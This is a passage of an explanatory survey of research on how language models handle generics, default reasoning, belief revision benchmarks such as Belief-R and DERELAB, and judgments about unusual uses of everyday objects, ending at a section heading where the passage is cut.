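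No theory of generics explains why mentioning a hoe should make a model less likely to accept that birds fly. The models may have changed their answers partly because the question was repeated, since people often ask again when they doubt the first answer. If so, repetition also caused some of the drop after penguins were mentioned, and the exception itself mattered less than the experiment suggests. Either way, these models abandoned generalisations they should have kept.

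Newer models seem to have a better grasp of generics in isolation. In *Why Do LLMs Accept Generics?*, Abassy, Feng and colleagues (2026) asked twelve models, including the recent reasoning models Gemini 3.8 Flash and Qwen3.8-Flash, to rate how acceptable generics are. Most of the larger models reject "Canadians are right-handed", as people do, even though most Canadians are right-handed. This suggests that these models don't read a generic as a claim about most members of a kind. The models also weigh how common a property is against how distinctive it is of the kind, as people do, but less clearly. The study did not challenge the models with exceptions, so it doesn't show whether a model that accepts a generic such as "Birds fly" would still accept it after reading about a penguin.

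### One dog without a tail

Kirkpatrick and Sterken tested a much wider range of inferences. They took 20 patterns from the literature on non-monotonic logic and put them to 28 models as yes-or-no questions. Their main score covers the patterns whose correct answers are uncontroversial among experts. These include Tweety the penguin and the conflict over Nixon's pacifism, as well as the following:

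- **Applying a default.** Dogs have tails and David is a dog, so David has a tail.
- **Reasoning backwards.** Adults have driving licences and Mary doesn't have one, so Mary isn't an adult.
- **Blocking a default.** Birds fly and Tweety is a bird, but Tweety doesn't fly. One can't infer that he does.
- **Ignoring someone else's exception.** Dogs have tails, and David and Chuck are dogs. Chuck has no tail, but David still does.
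- **Keeping unaffected properties.** Dogs are hairy and have four legs. Fido has only three, but he is still hairy. A reasoner who fails here has the drowning problem.

Seven models scored above 90%, led by Claude 3 Opus at 96.5% and Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 96.0%. Code Llama 34B scored only 6.5%, far below the 50% expected from guessing. Scores on questions with invented words ("Zarpies live in the ocean") correlated at 0.95 with scores on the ordinary versions, so the models' knowledge of dogs and birds seems to have mattered little.

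Across all 28 models, accuracy averaged 87.0% on questions about a blocked default but only 59.2% on questions in which someone else was the exception, like the one about Chuck and David. The typical model was good at giving up a conclusion that the premises contradicted, but it often treated Chuck's missing tail as a reason to doubt that David had one. The crude rule that fits Llama 3's answers about the Wumox would produce the same error, because the sentence about Chuck is a denial.

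Experts, rather than ordinary people, decided which of these answers count as correct. Kirkpatrick and Sterken cite experiments in which people often hesitated to apply a default to an individual they knew was an exception to another default. Someone who learns that Fido has three legs may wonder what else is unusual about him. A model that hesitates in the same way is wrong by the experts' standard, but it may be following human habits rather than failing to reason.

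### "Reasonably infer" and "deductively follow"

We can reasonably infer from "dogs have tails" that David the dog has a tail, but this doesn't follow deductively, because David might be an exception. It would follow from "all dogs have tails". Kirkpatrick and Sterken tested whether models make this distinction by asking each question in three versions. The table shows the average results for the simplest pattern, in which the model applies a default to one individual.

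| Premise | Question | Correct answer | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dogs have tails | Can we defeasibly infer it? | Yes | 80.5% |
| Dogs have tails | Does it deductively follow? | No | 25.1% |
| All dogs have tails | Does it deductively follow? | Yes | 74.8% |

An accuracy of 25.1% in the second row means that the models answered "yes" about 75% of the time. On average, they answered "yes" just as often when the word "all" turned the premise from a generic into a universal statement. Models that did better on the reasonable inference tended to do worse at recognising that it wasn't deductive, with a correlation of −0.68 between the two scores.

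Kirkpatrick and Sterken offer two possible explanations. The models may not distinguish a reasonable inference from a deductive one, or they may read "dogs have tails" as "all dogs have tails", which would make the inference deductive. Some models may just tend to answer "yes" whatever the question. People also confuse general statements with "all" statements. *Exceptions, Instantiations, and Overgeneralization* (Allaway, Bhagavatula and colleagues, 2024) reports that people accept "all ducks lay eggs" about half the time, and almost 20% of the time even when they have just agreed that male ducks don't. Allaway and colleagues found a similar tendency in language models.

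The wording of the questions is also a problem. "Defeasibly" is a technical term, and a model may be able to reason by default but not interpret the term correctly. When Kirkpatrick and Sterken replaced "defeasibly infer" with "reasonably infer" in the questions about Chuck and David, scores on the two versions correlated at only 0.47, so a model's performance depended considerably on the wording.

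### Why did writing out the steps lower the scores?

For the scores above, Kirkpatrick and Sterken told the models to answer only "yes" or "no". In a further test, they asked the models to explain their reasoning step by step before answering, which is called chain-of-thought prompting. This often helps with mathematics, but here it lowered accuracy by an average of 11.14 points among the 18 models that had scored above 75% without it.

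Results varied widely between models. Yi Chat 34B and two versions of Llama 2 lost between 33 and 42 points each, together more than half of the total loss. Without these three, the average loss is under 6 points. Claude 3.5 Sonnet lost only 0.3 points, and both versions of GPT-4o improved, one from 78.2% to 95.7%. Choosing only models that did well without explanations also makes a fall more likely, because the short prompt will have happened to suit some of them, raising their scores on it. The ten weaker models gained 9 points on average, so the average loss over all 28 was only about 4 points. Still, 14 of the 18 stronger models got worse.

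The written explanations suggest why. In one question, the premises are that hummingbirds drink nectar, Henry and Frank are hummingbirds, Frank doesn't drink nectar, and Henry is quick. Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash was asked whether one can defeasibly infer that Henry drinks nectar. It wrote that Frank contradicts the general statement about hummingbirds, as if one exception could refute it. It still called it likely that Henry drinks nectar, but added that Frank makes the inference defeasible, meaning that it could be false, and answered "no". Any defeasible inference could be false, so that possibility is no reason to reject this one.

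Prompting a model to think carefully leads it to look for exceptions, which always exist. If it then requires certainty, it will reject inferences that it would have accepted without reflection. Kirkpatrick and Sterken compare this to overthinking in people, who also do worse at some tasks when they put their thoughts into words.

The models' explanations also seem to reveal misunderstandings that a one-word answer hides. In an example with invented creatures, GPT-4 wrote that "Snerfs are happy" implies that all snerfs are happy. It found a contradiction with another generic, "Quandles are not happy", and declined to conclude that snerfs who are quandles are happy. That is the correct answer, but the two generics contradict each other only if both are universal. Other explanations treated an exception as a counterexample to the generic, or rejected a reasonable inference because it wasn't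 logically guaranteed.

A model that requires certainty will mainly reject generalisations that should stand. It would rarely keep a conclusion that should fall, because without proof it would have little basis for concluding that Tweety can fly. GPT-4o improved when it wrote out its steps, so writing out steps doesn't always lead to this mistake. Kirkpatrick and Sterken did not test any reasoning models, so the 11-point loss doesn't show how those models would do.

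## Do models withdraw a conclusion once it is defeated?

A test can give a model the rule, the exception and the question together, but in a conversation facts arrive one at a time, and a new fact may overturn an answer the model has already given. Psychologists studied how people respond to such facts long before anyone tested language models.

### The library that might be closed

In *Suppressing valid inferences with conditionals*, the psychologist Ruth Byrne (1989) gave students two premises: if a woman has an essay to finish, she will study late in the library, and she has an essay to finish. They chose whether it necessarily followed that she will study late, that she will not, or that she may or may not. A second group read the same premises and a third, that she will study late in the library if she has some textbooks to read. For a third group, the added premise was that she will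 study late in the library if it stays open.

*Cognitive Argumentation and the Suppression Task* (2020) reports that 96% of the first group concluded that she would study late. *Conditionals, Context, and the Suppression Effect* reports that only 38% of the third group did. Textbooks give her a second reason to study and leave the first intact, but she can't study in a closed library, however urgent the essay. The students had no information that the library was closed, only a reminder that it might be. An open library is a precondition that people take for granted until something brings it to mind, like the oars in McCarthy's rowboat.

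Psychologists call this the suppression effect. Byrne compared separate groups, so her experiment shows that people draw the conclusion less often when they know of the further condition, but it does not show individuals changing their minds.

### Belief-R

*Belief Revision* (Wilie, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2024) turned Byrne's task into Belief-R, a test for language models. A model first answers a question with two premises, then answers again with a third premise added. If the third premise is a further requirement, like the open library, the model should change its answer to "may or may not". If it is only an alternative reason, like the textbooks, the model should keep its answer.

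Wilie and colleagues used GPT-4 to write the premises from everyday events in ATOMIC, one of the datasets Rudinger and colleagues used for their strengtheners and weakeners. Five people answered each question, and the researchers kept only those on which at least four agreed, about 65%. Half of the final questions run the inference backwards, from "she will not study late" to "she has no essay to finish". The researchers reused the judgements from the forward versions for these backward questions.

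The final set has 1,074 questions that call for a change and 670 that do not. The main score is the average of the accuracy on each kind. The table gives results in per cent for four of the larger models, which answered without writing out their reasoning.

| | Should change | Should keep | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 16.8 | 86.7 | 51.7 |
| Llama 3 70B | 11.0 | 92.1 | 51.5 |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 19.7 | 82.7 | 51.2 |
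| Mixtral 8x22B | 35.4 | 36.6 | 36.0 |
| Never changing a correct first answer | 0 | 100 | 50 |

The last row gives a calculated score, not a test result, for a model that ignores the third premise. The best models scored little higher, with GPT-4 Turbo less than two points above it. Asking the models to plan or to write out their steps raised the average score by about one point at most.

Wilie and colleagues describe a trade-off in which models that were better at changing their answers when necessary were worse at keeping them when no change was needed. One would also expect this trade-off from models that can't tell the two cases apart. If a model answers "may or may not" more often regardless of the third premise, its accuracy rises on the cases that require a change and falls on the others.

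### Stubborn or literal?

A model can score low on Belief-R without being bad at revising its conclusions, because the test question is what *necessarily* follows if the premises are true. In classical logic, the essay and the first rule prove that she will study late, whatever else is added. *A Quantitative Symbolic Approach to Individual Human Reasoning* (2022) points out that the conclusion was logically valid for all three of Byrne's groups. GPT-4 Turbo's usual answer is therefore correct in classical logic.

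Other evidence suggests that models do tend to read "if" literally. *Tracing the ongoing emergence of human-like reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) compared 313 people with 25 models in four languages. People used the context to work out what a speaker meant by a conditional sentence. The models handled the sentence's strict logical meaning reliably but used the context much less consistently.

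Literal reading can't explain all the errors. A strictly literal reasoner would keep every valid conclusion, but GPT-3.5 Turbo was right on only 55.2% of the questions where it should have kept its conclusion.

*DeltaLogic* (Dhanda, 2026) avoids the ambiguity by editing the premises of logic problems so that the correct new answer is clear. Qwen3-1.7B, a small model from Alibaba, answered 66.7% of the original problems correctly but only 46.7% after the edit. It was right every time the edit added support for the statement in question, but wrong every time the edit removed the support or added a fact that defeated the statement. Phi-4-mini, a somewhat larger model from Microsoft, answered 85% correctly after the edit. Dhanda used only 20 or 30 problems per model, and none of the models was large, so these results don't show how leading chat assistants would perform.

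### One new fact at a time

DERELAB, the 2026 test by Sadhu and colleagues, tests larger models in longer conversations. A program builds a network of default rules, invents names for the things in it, and turns each link into a sentence. It then reveals one fact per turn and, after each one, traces the paths through the network to compute the correct answer, so nobody has to label the questions by hand. The main test has 900 conversations with 18,390 questions.

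The following conversation is invented but has the same format. The model first reads that tools are generally made of titanium, that things made of titanium are generally stored in sheds, and that the Zibber is a tool. The hypothesis is that the Zibber is stored in a shed. The correct answer at this point is "yes", because the two rules together support the hypothesis. The model then receives new facts, each followed by two questions.

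| New fact | Does the information support the hypothesis? | Effect of the fact |
|---|---|---|
| The Zibber is made of titanium | Yes | Strengthening |
| The Zibber is blue | Yes | No effect |
| The Zibber is an exception to the rule about sheds | No | Weakening |
| The Zibber does not make a sound | No | No effect |

The third fact breaks the chain. The fourth contains a "not" but is irrelevant to sheds, so a model that reacts to negative wording would mislabel it. The real chains have five to ten properties in the easier conversations and ten to twenty in the harder ones. In some conversations, two experts disagree and the model must follow the more reliable one.

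Other conversations are about inheritance, in which kinds of things pass properties down to their subtypes. If one type of tool turns out not to be made of titanium, its subtypes aren't either, but other types of tool still are. These conversations include only the first of the two questions.

### The bias gap

Sadhu and colleagues compare two kinds of turn, in both of which the model has just answered "yes". In one, the new fact confirms the hypothesis, and in the other it defeats it. The bias gap is the difference in accuracy:

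Bias gap = accuracy on confirming updates − accuracy on defeating updates

A model that always repeats "yes" has a gap of 100 points, since it gets every confirming update right and every defeating update wrong. The gap is zero whenever a model is equally accurate on both kinds of update, even if that accuracy is low.

The table shows results for the chains of default rules, with accuracy in per cent and the gap in points. The last column gives the share of defeating updates that the model correctly labelled "weakening".

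| | Confirming | Defeating | Gap | Labelled "weakening" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 97.0 | 3.5 | 94 | 64.3 |
| GPT-5-mini | 87.1 | 20.3 | 67 | 95.4 |
| Qwen3-32B | 97.6 | 30.7 | 67 | 80.3 |
| Qwen3-32B, extended thinking | 88.1 | 87.3 | 1 | 70.8 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 69.7 | 14.9 | 55 | 85.1 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 99.4 | 90.7 | 9 | 97.0 |

GPT-5.1 revised its answer correctly after only 3.5% of the defeating updates, though it got 71.2% of them right on inheritance. Google's Gemma 4 31B did well on the default chains without extended thinking.

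Sadhu and colleagues interpret the gap as confirmation bias, the tendency to accept evidence that fits one's beliefs and resist evidence that doesn't. A simpler explanation is that the models tend to repeat their previous answer. After a confirming update, the correct answer is always the one the model has just given, so a model that ignored all new facts would show the largest possible gap. The analysis of the bias gap leaves out turns in which a new fact restores a defeated conclusion. Those turns would help to separate the two explanations, because a model would have to change "no" back to "yes".

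Some errors may also come from losing track of a long chain. In *Assessing the Belief Consistency of Large Language Models*, Tsujimura, Rikters and colleagues make a related criticism of tests with fixed correct answers, which don't separate a model's ability to solve the task from the consistency of its beliefs.

Some models also abandon conclusions that they should keep, which the gap doesn't measure. In the easier branching hierarchies, Llama 3.1 8B switched to a wrong answer after 36.2% of the irrelevant updates, compared with 0.9% for GPT-5.1. On the default chains, when the hypothesis had already been defeated, Llama 3.1 70B labelled 83.9% of negative-sounding but irrelevant facts "weakening". This resembles the errors about the Wumox, where many models treated "not" as a sign of bad news.

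### The right label and the wrong answer

GPT-5-mini labelled 95.4% of the defeating updates "weakening" but gave the correct new answer on only 20.3%. So on at least three-quarters of them, it labelled the update correctly but still gave the wrong conclusion. Sadhu and colleagues describe this as knowing something without putting it into the answer.

The paper reports that models kept answering "yes" after a defeating update, but GPT-5-mini may often have answered "unknown", which also counts as wrong. Another measurement in the paper supports this possibility. It is how often a model still ended with its original answer in stretches of conversation where the correct answer had changed. GPT-5-mini did so in only 2% of cases, and a model that routinely kept saying "yes" would probably have a much higher rate. GPT-5.1 did so in 43% and Qwen3-32B without extended thinking in 48%, so these two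 often did keep their first answer.

"Unknown" is also a reasonable answer about the Zibber. The exception removes the reason to think it is in a shed but provides no reason to think it is somewhere else. In Reiter's system, the default rule would no longer apply, and nothing would follow about where the Zibber is. "No" is correct if the question is whether the information supports the hypothesis, but "unknown" is better if the question is whether the Zibber is in the shed.

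The instructions for the default chains listed "yes", "no" and "unknown" without explaining when to use each. The instructions for inheritance said to answer "no" if something explicitly blocks the property for the thing in question, and "unknown" if one can't tell. With those instructions, GPT-5-mini got 99.7% of the defeating updates right. The clearer instructions may not be the whole reason, since the inheritance conversations are also simpler. Still, the low score of 20.3% on the default chains is weak evidence that GPT-5-mini tends to keep a conclusion after it is defeated.

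### What would people answer?

Sadhu and colleagues did not test people on their conversations. Experiments on similar problems suggest that people would often disagree with the computed answers. *Psychological Evidence for Assumptions of Path-Based Inheritance Reasoning* tested the kind of theory that DERELAB uses to compute them. Where that theory applies the specificity principle, which gives priority to the narrower class, people tended to be undecided.

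In *Human Benchmarks on AI's Benchmark Problems*, Elio and Pelletier (1993) gave 80 students four problems from a list that logicians drew up to test theories of default reasoning. DERELAB's questions draw on the same list. In one problem, electric drills are normally stored in a cabinet, but one of two drills is on the workbench. The logicians' answer is that the other drill is in the cabinet.

Across the four problems, students gave the logicians' answer 58.5% of the time and said "can't tell" 17.6%. They gave the logicians' answer less often when the two objects had more in common. On two of the problems, they said "can't tell" more often when deciding what a robot should conclude than when deciding for themselves. Elio and Pelletier suggest that people want robots to be more cautious. These problems test whether people keep a conclusion when something else is the exception, so they don't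 measure how often people withdraw one.

### Asking the questions in reverse

In the standard version of DERELAB, the model first answers whether the hypothesis still has support and then labels the effect of the new fact, so the first answer could influence the label. To test this, Sadhu and colleagues reversed the order of the questions for six open models, including Qwen3-32B without extended thinking.

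Most of the models became much worse at recognising weakeners. Gemma 4 31B's accuracy on them fell from 97.0% to 26.4%, and Qwen3-32B's fell from 80.3% to 41.4%. Sadhu and colleagues conclude that the original scores overstated how well these models understood an update when they decided on their answer. They argue that a model that has just changed "yes" to "no" needs little further reasoning to call the new fact a weakener.

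That fits Gemma 4 31B, which had usually changed its answer correctly, but not Qwen3-32B, which usually gave the right label just after giving the wrong answer. Both models also became worse at recognising strengtheners. The label may be harder to get right when a model hasn't yet evaluated whether the conclusion holds.

Reversing the order of the questions did not remove the bias against revising. The bias gap stayed about the same for Gemma 4 31B and grew from 67 to 82 points for Qwen3-32B. Another Gemma model went from no gap to one of 26 points. So labelling a fact as a weakener first did not help these models to act on it. The experiment did not include GPT-5.1 or GPT-5-mini, so it is unclear how much GPT-5-mini's 95.4% depended on the order of the questions.

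### What extended thinking changed

Qwen3-32B can answer directly or write out intermediate steps first, so the effect of reasoning can be tested within a single model. Extended thinking, the second mode, raised its accuracy on defeating updates from 30.7% to 87.3% and reduced the bias gap from 67 points to 1. On inheritance, the gap fell from 30 points to about 7. On the default chains, the model kept an outdated first answer in 3% of cases, down from 48%.

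The gap on the default chains narrowed partly because accuracy on confirming updates fell from 97.6% to 88.1%. But accuracy on defeating updates rose by about six times as much.

The instructions partly explain the gain. They told the models to output only the answer word, so a model without extended thinking had to follow a chain of up to twenty properties without writing out any steps. Its mistakes may be due as much to this restriction as to a tendency to keep defeated conclusions. By contrast, Kirkpatrick and Sterken found that writing out steps made many stronger models less accurate. They tested short arguments, in which few steps can go wrong, and the typical mistake was to require certainty. DERELAB also requires a model to keep track of many facts.

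GPT-5-mini, the only other reasoning model in the test, had a gap of 67 points on the default chains and almost none on inheritance. Two reasoning configurations are too few to show how reasoning affects performance in general, especially since unclear answer options may have affected one of them. Sadhu and colleagues tested no Claude or Gemini models, and GPT-5.1 is older than GPT-6.1 Sol, which Jhang tested on everyday evidence.

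### What invented words leave out

The invented names prevent a model from relying on memorised facts. It may have memorised that penguins don't fly, without reasoning about the exception, but its training data can't include anything about Zibbers. The names also remove the knowledge people use to recognise a problem. *How knowledge interferes with reasoning* (1999) gives the example that Ann visits the Guggenheim if she is in New York, and also if it is still open. People can see why closing would matter because they know what a museum is, and they couldn't tell whether a closed "romsan" would keep Ann from her visit. DERELAB avoids this difficulty by stating its exceptions explicitly, so it tests following rules more than noticing what could go wrong.

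Sadhu and colleagues also tested seven models with the names of real objects, such as "mandolin," in place of the invented names. Accuracy on the default chains changed by less than five points. All seven improved on branching hierarchies, by 2 to 24 points. Unfamiliar names therefore don't explain the errors on the default chains. But the rules were the same in both versions, so this comparison can't show whether models would revise their conclusions more readily when they can infer why a new fact matters.

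## Do models know what objects can be used for in unusual circumstances?

People can easily judge whether a real object would work as a hammer, but not whether a "Zibber" would, because an invented name carries no information about weight or shape. The psychologist James Gibson coined the term "affordance" for the actions that an environment makes possible for an animal, so an affordance depends on the user as well as the object. *Distributional Semantics Still Can't Account for Affordances* (Jones, Chang and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a chair, which affords sitting to a person but not to an elephant. Glenberg and Robertson (2000), in *Symbol Grounding and Meaning*, add that an adult can hold up a chair to keep off a snarling dog, while a small child can't lift it. A person can also stand on a chair to change a light bulb. A visitor could physically sit on a chair displayed in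 a museum, but social norms rule that out.

A language model can recall a use for an object if its training text describes it, such as sitting on a chair. But people seldom write about less obvious uses. People who have handled both objects know that a golf club would be better than a ham sandwich for chipping ice off a windscreen, although they have probably never read about using either that way. When no text describes a use, the model has to work it out from the object's properties and the goal. Some tests of affordances (the uses an object allows) mainly measure recall, while others are designed so that recall doesn't help.

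### A map, a rock and a fire

*Embodied, Situated, and Grounded Intelligence*, a workshop report (Millhouse, Moses and Mitchell, 2022), explains Glenberg's research with the example that a map can be used to fan flames but a rock can't. One of Glenberg's experiments from 2000 used 18 similar short scenarios. In one, Erik wades barefoot in a lake and then dries his feet with his towel, his shirt or his glasses. People rated the shirt as much more sensible than the glasses, although few of them had probably read about drying feet with either.

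Glenberg and Robertson compared people with Latent Semantic Analysis (LSA), an early program that represents each word by about 300 numbers, calculated from the texts it appears in. Words with similar numbers count as related. They chose the objects so that LSA would score the shirt and the glasses as equally unrelated to the scenario. This built LSA's failure into the test, as WinoVenti partly built in BERT-large's failure. The experiment still shows that people used information that LSA lacked, but not that every program trained on text must lack it.

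Jones and colleagues therefore gave the same scenarios to BERT, RoBERTa and GPT-3. They measured each model's surprisal for the object's name, which is −log₂ of the probability the model assigns to that word. A word with a probability of 1/8 has a surprisal of 3, and one with a probability of 1/16 has 4. A model sensitive to affordances should assign a higher surprisal to "glasses" than to "shirt". Only GPT-3 showed a reliable difference of this kind.

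Jones and colleagues also asked 123 students to rate how sensible the sentences were. Whether the object suited the action explained 34% of the variation in the ratings, while GPT-3's surprisal explained 13%. The researchers conclude that people use more than the statistics of words.

That comparison is not quite fair to GPT-3. The students judged whether an action made sense, but surprisal measures how unlikely a word is to appear. Drying one's feet with a shirt is sensible, yet writers rarely mention it, so a good model of text should still assign the word somewhat high surprisal. But GPT-3 may also have had an unfair advantage, because the scenarios had been public since 2000 and could have been in its training data. When someone at the workshop asked whether they were, Jones replied that there was no way to know.

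### Does judging a new use require a body?

Glenberg and Robertson used their results to support a broader argument about meaning:

1. A program such as LSA represents a word only by its relations to other words.
2. Such relations alone can't give words a meaning. A traveller who looks up a foreign sign in a dictionary written entirely in the same foreign language finds only more words to look up. Philosophers call this the symbol grounding problem.
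3. To judge a new use, a reader must connect the words to actual objects, or to memories of what such objects look and feel like, and derive from these what the objects allow.
4. People can do so because their concepts keep a record of perception and bodily action.

It follows that a system trained only on text can't tell sensible new uses from nonsense.

The conclusion is a prediction about behaviour, so it can be wrong even if the second premise is right about meaning. A system that understands nothing could still choose the shirt if text contains enough clues. Even if no one has written that a warm thermos can press the wrinkles out of a skirt, a model could learn that what works for an iron may work for a warm thermos if people write about the two in similar ways. GPT-3's partial success fits this reply, since OpenAI trained it on roughly a hundred times as much text as Google used for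 BERT.

Jones and colleagues also cite an experiment by Brendan Johns and Michael Jones (2012), who added people's descriptions of how things look and feel to a program's word statistics. The program then rated the towel as most closely related to the action, the shirt next and the glasses last, as people do. This suggests that LSA lacked perceptual information. But the program got this information as data, without a body, so the result supports the third premise more than the fourth.

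The failures of BERT and RoBERTa don't show that a body is necessary either. Jones and colleagues list other things these models might lack, including innate concepts, an ability to deliberate, and a place to store intermediate results. Experiments that limit people's experience with an object, or interfere with their use of bodily memories, would give more direct evidence about how people judge what an object can be used for.

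At the workshop, one participant suggested that knowledge of causes may be more basic than knowledge of affordances. People can infer that the moon would melt if it fell into the sun, even though nobody could ever do anything with the moon. Glenberg replied that people might reason by analogy with familiar events, such as putting ice in a hot drink. The disagreement then depends on whether someone who had only read about ice could use the same analogy.

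### Uses that a model can recall

Forbes, Holtzman and Choi (2019), in *Do Neural Language Representations Learn Physical Commonsense?*, tested separately whether models know what objects are used for and whether they know what those uses imply. People labelled objects in photographs with properties, such as "squishy" or "expensive", and with the actions that came to mind. The researchers then trained several models to judge whether an object has a property, whether it has a use, and whether a property goes with a use. The third judgment requires inferring, for example, that something people plug in runs on electricity.

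BERT did best. Its F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1 and penalises both missed and false matches, was 0.88 for matching objects with uses, compared with 0.80 for a human expert. This task was easy, since always giving the most common answer for each use would have scored 0.82. BERT scored only 0.37 at matching uses with properties.

Forbes and colleagues conclude that models learn which uses and properties go with an object but can't reason from one to the other. But the human expert scored only 0.40 on the task that tests this reasoning. The expert's lead is much larger when the score weights every use equally, however often it occurs (0.65 against 0.36), or every property equally (0.67 against 0.25). Some of the difficulty probably comes from the labels, which describe particular objects in photographs that the expert didn't see. Knowing that someone picked up an object doesn't tell you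 whether it was squishy. The human scores also rest on only 50 examples per task.

BERT did no better with uses and properties that people often write about. Forbes and colleagues took this as a sign that models would need new designs, not more data, to gain the missing skill. GPT-3's success with Erik's shirt casts doubt on that, because GPT-3 is the same general type of network as BERT, but much larger and trained on far more text.

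*TEXT2AFFORD* (Adak, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) added context by placing objects in sentences. For example, an apple on a tree can be eaten or rolled, but an apple logo can't. For each of 2,368 sentence-object pairs, annotators judged whether a person could perform 15 actions on the object, such as lifting, throwing, riding and sitting on it. Some annotators asked whether "throw" applies to kittens, since, as with the museum chair, the action is possible but not acceptable.

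Three people without training in the task were right about 88% of the time on a sample. Without training on the dataset, the best language model, a version of BART, scored 65%, and GPT-3.5 Turbo scored 41%. The scoring rule exaggerates the gap because it counts a possible action as correct only if the model ranks it above every action that the object doesn't allow. If a model that gives yes-or-no answers mistakenly says that someone can ride a bangle, all its correct answers about the bangle count as failures.

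Some of the errors plainly came from word association. The top suggestion for "table salt" was to sit on it, and the top suggestion for "window sill" was to look through it. The models had apparently responded to the words "table" and "window".

Adak and colleagues say that models reason poorly about uncommon uses of objects. But their main results don't score common and uncommon uses separately, and most of the correct answers are everyday actions such as grasping and lifting. The test therefore mostly measures recall and the ability to notice when a sentence describes an unusual version of a familiar object, such as an apple.

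### When the cup is upside down

A cup holds water only if it is upright. Linguists call the arrangement that an object must be in for a use to work its habitat. Ghaffari and Krishnaswamy, in *Large Language Models Are Challenged by Habitat-Centered Reasoning*, give the relation between a habitat and a use as a formula:

C → [π]R

If an object is in arrangement C, called its habitat, then action π always produces result R. For the cup, C is being upright, π is pouring in water, and R is that the cup contains the water. When the cup is upside down, C is false, and R no longer follows from the formula. The habitat is a precondition that people rarely state, like the presence of oars in McCarthy's rowboat.

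In 2024, Ghaffari and Krishnaswamy tested 16 open models, five of which also received pictures, on 210 multiple-choice questions. Ninety-four of the questions asked about uses, such as whether a cardboard box or a solid block can contain something. A model can answer many of these from memory. The other 116 asked about arrangements. In one, a jar stands upside down on a carpet with a glass on top of it, and the model must say which part of the jar touches the glass. Few texts describe such a scene, so the model has to work out that the jar's bottom is now at the top. Two people answered all the questions and never disagreed.

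| | Best model | Guessing |
|---|---|---|
| Questions about uses | 77% | 32% |
| Questions about arrangements | 57% | 48% |

The second row gives no clear evidence that any of the models could work out arrangements at all. If 16 models had guessed independently on 116 such questions, the highest score would have averaged about 56%.

Ghaffari and Krishnaswamy attribute the difficulty to what people leave out of their writing. People commonly write that chairs are for sitting on, but rarely that a chair must be upright for this, or that its legs point up when its seat points down. The models' errors fit this explanation. BLIP, a small model that accepts images, still associated "legs" with "downward" when it was given a photograph of an overturned chair. It also associated "lid" with the top of an overturned jar, where the jar's base was.

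Stacks of objects were especially hard. LLaVA 1.6-34B, the best of the models that accepted pictures, failed 10 of the 15 stacking questions no matter which picture it received. In one of these questions, a mug stands upside down on an upside-down bowl, with a can on top, and the model must determine whether the mug's opening is blocked.

Ghaffari and Krishnaswamy's results show that a model can know what an object is used for without knowing when the object can be used that way. However, they tested none of the leading commercial models of the time, and the models they did test now lag far behind current ones, so the results are poor evidence of whether a current assistant would make the same mistake.

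### Sweeping the floor with a wig

In an experiment by Yiu, Kosoy and Gopnik (2023), people and models had to draw a circle without a compass. They could use a stove, a round-bottomed teapot or a ruler, which people associate with compasses. Across a set of such problems, adults chose the suitable object 95.7% of the time, children 85.2% and GPT-4 75.9%. Yiu and colleagues suggested that learning from text may not be enough for this kind of innovation. In *Reasoning about Affordances*, Gjerde, Cheung and Lagnado (2025) point out that nobody concluded from these results that children can't innovate, even though children trailed adults by slightly more than GPT-4 trailed children.

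Gjerde and colleagues wrote 20 new problems with four options each. In one, the task is to take a hot cake out of the oven without oven mittens, using a beach towel, a saucepan lid, a chef's hat or a balloon. The towel is right, the balloon is irrelevant, and the lid and the hat are wrong answers that a model might choose because they are associated with kitchens. The problems therefore measure whether a model can work out a use for an object, although its training data will have included other improvised tools.

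In a second experiment, the researchers tested 296 people and four models on three versions of the problems. One version had the usual four options, one had nine, and one showed the four options as pictures. The table gives accuracy in per cent.

| | Four options | Nine options | Four pictures |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 88.2 | 79.1 | 85.3 |
| GPT-4o | 81.3 | 71.0 | 83.3 |
| GPT-4o, judging each option first | 86.0 | – | 83.0 |
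| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 75.3 | 65.3 | 47.3 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, judging each option first | 81.0 | – | 59.7 |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 51.0 | 32.3 | – |
| GPT-3.5 | 46.7 | 35.3 | – |
| Guessing | 25 | 11 | 25 |

GPT-4o came close to human accuracy, and the difference was not statistically significant when it judged each option before choosing. In the first experiment, with the same 20 problems, it had scored about 12 points below people when it could only name an object, and less than one point below them when it wrote out its judgements. Writing out steps helped here, unlike in Kirkpatrick and Sterken's test, perhaps because the task is to choose the best available option, so a model can't go wrong by requiring certainty.

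Pictures did not significantly change the scores of people or GPT-4o, but Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 28 points lower with them. It had solved most of the same problems in words, so a lack of knowledge about the objects can't be the main reason for its trouble with the pictures. It may have misidentified some of the objects, or failed to connect the pictures with its knowledge of them.

The written answers show that GPT-3.5, one of the older models, treated an object's usual purpose as a limit on what the object could do. When asked to sweep a floor without a broom, it never chose the wig, which it described as "a hair accessory and not a cleaning tool". GPT-4o chose the wig every time and compared the strands to bristles. For carrying water without a glass, the right answer was a swimming cap. GPT-3.5 argued against it on the grounds that a cap is designed to keep water out, but the same property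 would keep water in if someone turned the cap over.

Both GPT models did badly on one problem, which was to cut a cucumber into cubes without a kitchen knife. 80% of people chose a ruler, but the models usually chose a peeler and rejected the ruler as not sharp enough. Gjerde and colleagues suggest that, without handling such things, it may be hard to learn that a thin, hard edge will cut through something as soft as a cucumber. This fits the embodiment argument, but it is a single problem, and GPT-4o solved most of the others without any physical experience of the objects. Its overall score is strong evidence against the prediction that a system without a body can't recognise sensible new uses.

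The intended answer is never an object associated with the missing tool, so a model could rule out the associated objects and guess among the rest. This shortcut would score 50% with four options but only 20% with nine, so it can't explain GPT-4o's 71.0%. Because the problems include no cases in which the ordinary choice is right, they can't show whether a model would still choose the wig when a suitable brush was available.

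Some of the extra options are also arguably correct. For practising baseball tosses, the official answer is an apple, but the nine-option list also includes a volleyball and a table tennis ball. Both people and models may have scored lower with nine options partly because reasonable answers were marked wrong.

*MacGyver* (2024), a dataset by Tian and colleagues, tests whether models can find solutions on their own, which is harder than picking one from a list. Its problems call for unconventional uses of tools and may require combining several objects. A good answer has to be a workable plan, so a model must also work out how each step affects the next.

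### Which knife should the robot use?

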